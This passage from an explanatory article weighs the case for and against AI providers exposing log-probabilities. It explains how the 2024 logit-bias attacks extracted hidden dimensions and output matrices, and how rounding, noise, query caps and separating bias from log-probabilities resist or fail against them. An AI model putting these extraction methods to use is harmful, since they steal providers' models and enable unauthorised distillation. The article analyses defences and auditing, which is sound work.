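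| Reply at one position | Bits for token identities | Bits for values | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full log-probabilities | 0 | 1.6 million | 1.6 million |
| Top 20 | 271 | 320 | 591 |
| Top 20, values rounded to 8 bits | 271 | 160 | 431 |
| Top 5 | 76 | 80 | 156 |
| Returned token and its log-probability | 16.6 | 16 | 32.6 |
| Text only | 16.6 | 0 | 16.6 |

The top 20 can hold 36 times as much as text, but less than a two-thousandth of what the full vector can.

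Cutting the list to 20 also blocks the linear algebra behind the 2024 attacks. Repeating a prompt returns the same 20 tokens, so the other 99,980 stay hidden. New prompts don't help either, because if the hidden dimension is 4,096, each one adds 4,096 unknowns (its hidden vector) and only 20 equations. The attacks got around this by using a logit bias to push other tokens into the list.

A distiller can still train on the top 20 log-probabilities, and they are enough to detect that the model has changed or to identify the number format of its logits. Customers lose the log-probabilities of unlikely tokens, which they need to calculate the probability of a given passage.

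If an API returns only the sampled token's log-probability, customers can't see an alternative token's log-probability until the server samples that token, but one sample gives the exact value. A token with a probability of 0.01 appears about once in 100 draws, whereas estimating that probability to within 10% by counting takes 9,900 draws. Customers can still see how confident the model was in its answer, but not whether it had one strong alternative or many weak ones.

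### Coarser and noisier numbers

Rounding removes one bit per value for each binary digit dropped. With 8 bits, an API could report log-probabilities in steps of 0.1 over a range of about 25. Each value would be off by at most 0.05, or about 5% of the probability, even for a one-in-a-million token. Getting that close by counting sampled tokens would take 400 million draws.

Rounding can hide fine detail such as the number format, but two decimal places may still reveal it, because BF16 logits between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Rounding does little to conceal the hidden dimension from a caller with full vectors. Khilar found that the drop in the singular values, which reveals the dimension, remains even under heavy noise.

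Customers may notice the rounding before attackers do. A reported log-probability of −0.1 could mean any probability from 86% to 95%, so a program that accepts only answers above 90% could no longer apply that cutoff reliably.

Log-probabilities already contain some unintended noise. Chauvin and colleagues recorded GPT-4.1's values after the prompt "x" for two weeks in August 2025, and each one varied around a steady average. The server handles requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which can change the total because of rounding. In BF16, adding 0.003 to 1 gives 1, and adding 0.003 again still gives 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, and adding that to 1 gives 1.0078.

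For the caller, this variation is like the noise on Shannon's line. Suppose the caller's uncertainty about a log-probability has a standard deviation of s, the noise has a standard deviation of σ, and both follow a bell curve. One reply then carries

½ log₂(1 + s²/σ²)

bits about the true value. With s = 2 and σ = 0.1, that is 4.3 bits, however many digits the API prints. Averaging n replies divides σ by √n, so 100 replies raise the figure to 7.6 bits. Each further bit takes four times as many calls.

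A provider could deliberately add more noise, but it would take a lot to make log-probabilities as inaccurate as sampling. For a token with probability p, one noisy log-probability is about as inaccurate as an estimate from a single draw when the noise has a standard deviation of √((1 − p)/p). That is 1 when p is 0.5 and about 10 when p is 0.01, and noise of 10 on a natural logarithm would make the number useless to everyone.

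Averaging works only if the errors differ from call to call, so a provider can block it by adding the same noise every time it receives the same prompt. Carlini and colleagues simulated this noise on GPT-2, ada and babbage, and report that more noise makes extraction harder but also makes the outputs less useful. The noise still partly averages out when someone recovers the final matrix W, because it differs between prompts and they can use far more prompts than the minimum.

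### Separating logit bias from log-probabilities

OpenAI began restricting combinations of settings before the 2024 attacks. In 2023 it stopped customers from using log-probabilities with "echo", a setting that repeats the prompt in the reply. Together, the two had let a caller score any text in one call.

Carlini's group notified the affected companies of its attack in December 2023. After a 90-day disclosure period, Google changed its API, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. According to Carlini and colleagues, both companies limited queries that combined log-probabilities with a logit bias. At OpenAI, a bias still changes which token the server picks, but it no longer affects the list of log-probabilities the API returns.

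A top-20 reply can still leak at most 591 bits under this design, but the caller can't choose which 20 tokens to see. The API must also keep callers from using bias to choose which sampled token's log-probability they see. A large bias can force any token into the text, and if the API then reported that token's original log-probability, a caller could get the log-probability of every token in the vocabulary in 100,000 calls. The best text-only attack would need about 370,000 calls. A developer in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* writes that OpenAI masks the value when the sampled token is outside the top 20, which blocks this attack.

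Callers can still recover logits by applying a logit bias and observing the generated text, but this takes roughly 15 times as many queries. Honest users lose a convenient way to get the log-probability of a particular answer, such as "C" in a multiple-choice test, when it isn't among the log-probabilities the API returns.

Carlini and colleagues also suggest replacing logit bias with a block-list of forbidden tokens, and write that this would prevent their attack. It would do so only if the reported log-probabilities ignore the ban. In the book prompt, banning "floor" raises the probability of "table" from 1/2 to 4/7, which raises its log-probability by 0.134. The caller can then recover the original 12.5% probability of "floor" by calculating 1 − e^(−0.134). This is nearly the same as the 2024 attack that lowered a token's logit by 1 and measured the change in the top token's log-probability.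 A block-list would also prevent customers from making a word more likely, which logit bias allows.

Removing the setting altogether also blocks the bias searches on sampled text, but it takes the setting away from developers who use it to constrain a model's output or imitate the effects of fine-tuning.

A provider could change the model instead of the API. Carlini and colleagues describe adding a nonlinear step and another layer after W, so that the outputs no longer lie in a small subspace. But that layer would have at least 100,000 × 100,000 weights, or 10 billion, which is more than an entire 7-billion-parameter model. A smaller change is to pad W with extra columns and feed them random noise. Carlini and colleagues used this to make GPT-2 Small appear to have a hidden dimension of 1,024 instead of 768. This protects only the hidden dimension, so it does nothing against distillation.

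### Limits on repeated queries

Google has capped the number of requests with log-probabilities that a customer could make in a day. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a developer reports reaching the cap after three calls. The cap doesn't change the maximum that each token position can leak. If each call returned the top 20 log-probabilities for 1,000 tokens, three calls could return 1.8 million bits. But three calls a day would be too few to be useful to most customers.

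Carlini and colleagues consider a narrower limit on the number of biased queries per prompt. A provider whose API returns five log-probabilities could hide whether a model's hidden dimension is 4,096 by allowing 819 such queries, which would reveal at most 4,095 logits per prompt, one too few. The provider can't base the limit on the model's true hidden dimension, because the limit would then reveal it. An attacker can also spread queries over many accounts, as Anthropic says the distillers of Claude did. The provider therefore has to combine all its customers' records, which creates a privacy risk.

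Providers can also look for suspicious patterns of queries. Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers have often defeated earlier detectors of this kind.

### What the largest providers return

According to Anthropic's guide *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the service that lets developers use OpenAI's software with Claude ignores requests for log-probabilities and logit bias, and the log-probability field in its replies is always empty. The service covers every Claude model.

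Google's position changed within about a year. Dong (2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, with up to 20 alternatives per position, in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. A developer later reported in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* that code for Gemini 2.5 Flash worked one day and failed the next. Another reported the same for previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*. A newer Google interface lacks the settings for requesting log-probabilities, according to *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*.

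In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked whether the lack of logprobs was a bug or deliberate. The reply, in August 2026, was that the API was working as intended and "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The reply doesn't cover Gemini 4.

What OpenAI returns depends on the model and on whether the customer can turn off the model's reasoning, the hidden text it writes before answering. The first three rows of the table come from tests that developers posted in spring 2026 in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*. The last two come from OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, as it stood in late November.

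| Model | Log-probabilities with reasoning off |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Sampled token, and the top 5 |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex | Sampled token; server errors for the top 2 or more |
| GPT-5.4 | Sampled token; server errors for the top 2 or more at first, but the top 20 worked in a later test |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra | Permitted |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | Unavailable, because reasoning can't be turned off |

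The server errors look more like faults than deliberate restrictions, because when OpenAI refuses a request, its API returns a specific message, such as "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models".

Claude, Gemini 3.x, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't expose log-probabilities, but according to OpenAI's guide, three other GPT-6 models can return them. The guide doesn't mention GPT-6.2.

Log-probabilities are more common outside these companies. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues requested them from all 813 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Of the 710 endpoints that answered, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities. Fireworks AI and Azure returned 5 per position, xAI returned 8, and the others returned 20. The 164 included every available xAI model, several from OpenAI, and many open-weight models, which have no secret weights to extract. The figure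 counts endpoints rather than customers or traffic.

The three companies have also restricted the settings that help callers recover probabilities from text. Claude models from version 4.7 on reject any temperature below 1 and any top_p other than 0.99. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.6 Flash ignore temperature, top_p and top_k, according to a July 2026 post on Vincent Schmalbach's website that cites Google's migration guide. OpenAI tells developers to remove temperature and top_p from GPT-6 requests unless reasoning is off.

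These limits matter most for attacks and checks that rely on a temperature near 0. For example, the border-input test for model changes loses most of its advantage over ordinary prompts at temperature 1. With top_p fixed at 0.99, the server never samples the least likely tokens, which together hold roughly 1% of the probability but make up nearly all of the vocabulary. Counting samples therefore can't measure those tokens' probabilities, however many samples are drawn.

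### Documented and inferred reasons

Only the 2024 changes have a documented reason. Carlini and colleagues state that OpenAI and Google made them in response to the attack. The later statements give no reason. OpenAI's error message says that reasoning models don't support log-probabilities, and the reply on Google's forum says only that their absence is intended.

Google may have withdrawn log-probabilities from its newer models because of concern about distillation. Fear of extraction is another possible reason, but it fits the dates less well, because Google announced log-probabilities on Vertex AI in July 2025, 16 months after the fixes for the 2024 attacks, and withdrew them later. Both explanations are guesses. The developer who described OpenAI's masking suggests that OpenAI may have given up on log-probabilities because it already had to run a separate calculation to hide information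 about special tokens.

Part of the explanation may be that reasoning makes log-probabilities harder to interpret. Suppose a model's hidden reasoning leads to answer A in 60% of attempts and to B in the rest. The reasoning has already settled on an answer by the time the model writes it, so the model may give the answer token a probability of 0.99 either way. A customer would read that as 99% confidence, even though the model often gives the other answer. This would be a reason to drop log-probabilities for reasoning models even if they leaked nothing, and it fits OpenAI's decision to permit them when reasoning is off.

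### The case for keeping access

Confidence estimates are the most common use of log-probabilities. Dong's announcement describes a program that sorts restaurant reviews into positive, negative and neutral. The program accepts a label automatically if the label's probability is above a threshold such as 90%, and sends the review to a person if the top two labels are close. For one review, "Neutral" has a log-probability of −0.0214, or 98%, and "Positive" has 0.8%. With text alone, a developer would have to estimate these probabilities by sampling repeatedly. For a probability near 90%, it takes 36 samples to bring the standard error down to 5 percentage points. Autocomplete, another of Dong's examples, needs several likely next words at once.

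These estimates measure how likely the model is to write a token, not how likely the answer is to be true. Dong also uses an answer's average log-probability to judge whether retrieved documents support it, but demonstrates this on only three scenarios with a made-up knowledge base. Still, some developers had come to depend on log-probabilities as a measure of confidence. One writes in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* that moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini meant giving up that measure.

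Outside checks are the stronger argument, because a customer can't easily replace them. Chauvin and colleagues want them because a provider may switch to a cheaper version of a model at busy times, or an insider may tamper with it. In 2025, the version of Grok on X ran with an altered system prompt three times. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the changes and a bad update for the third. When Chauvin and colleagues asked providers about suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks AI didn't answer.

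A provider could cheat by recognising the test prompt and returning stored values, though it would risk embarrassment if this were discovered. A provider can also make the check more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which ruled out the one-token test there, though OpenAI's own API still allowed it.

Finlayson and colleagues argue that providers could treat this access as a feature, because it makes them more accountable. The argument is strong for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights and compute every log-probability. A host that hides them protects nothing and makes itself harder to check. Of the 37 changes that Chauvin and colleagues suspected, 34 affected open-weight models.

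Closed models carry a real risk, but mostly because of particular API designs. A top-20 list that ignores any bias stops the known attacks on W and keeps most of the benefit for customers. It still allows distillation, because the top 20 can give a student model most of the benefit of full probabilities, as Anshumann and colleagues found. Providers could reduce that risk by returning log-probabilities only for the first token of a reply. One position is enough to classify a review or check whether a model has changed, and it can hold at most 591 bits. A distiller would need 1,000 calls to get the same numbers for a 1,000-token answer, resending the text so far each time. A 16-token minimum, by contrast, makes the cheapest check more expensive without raising a distiller's costs.
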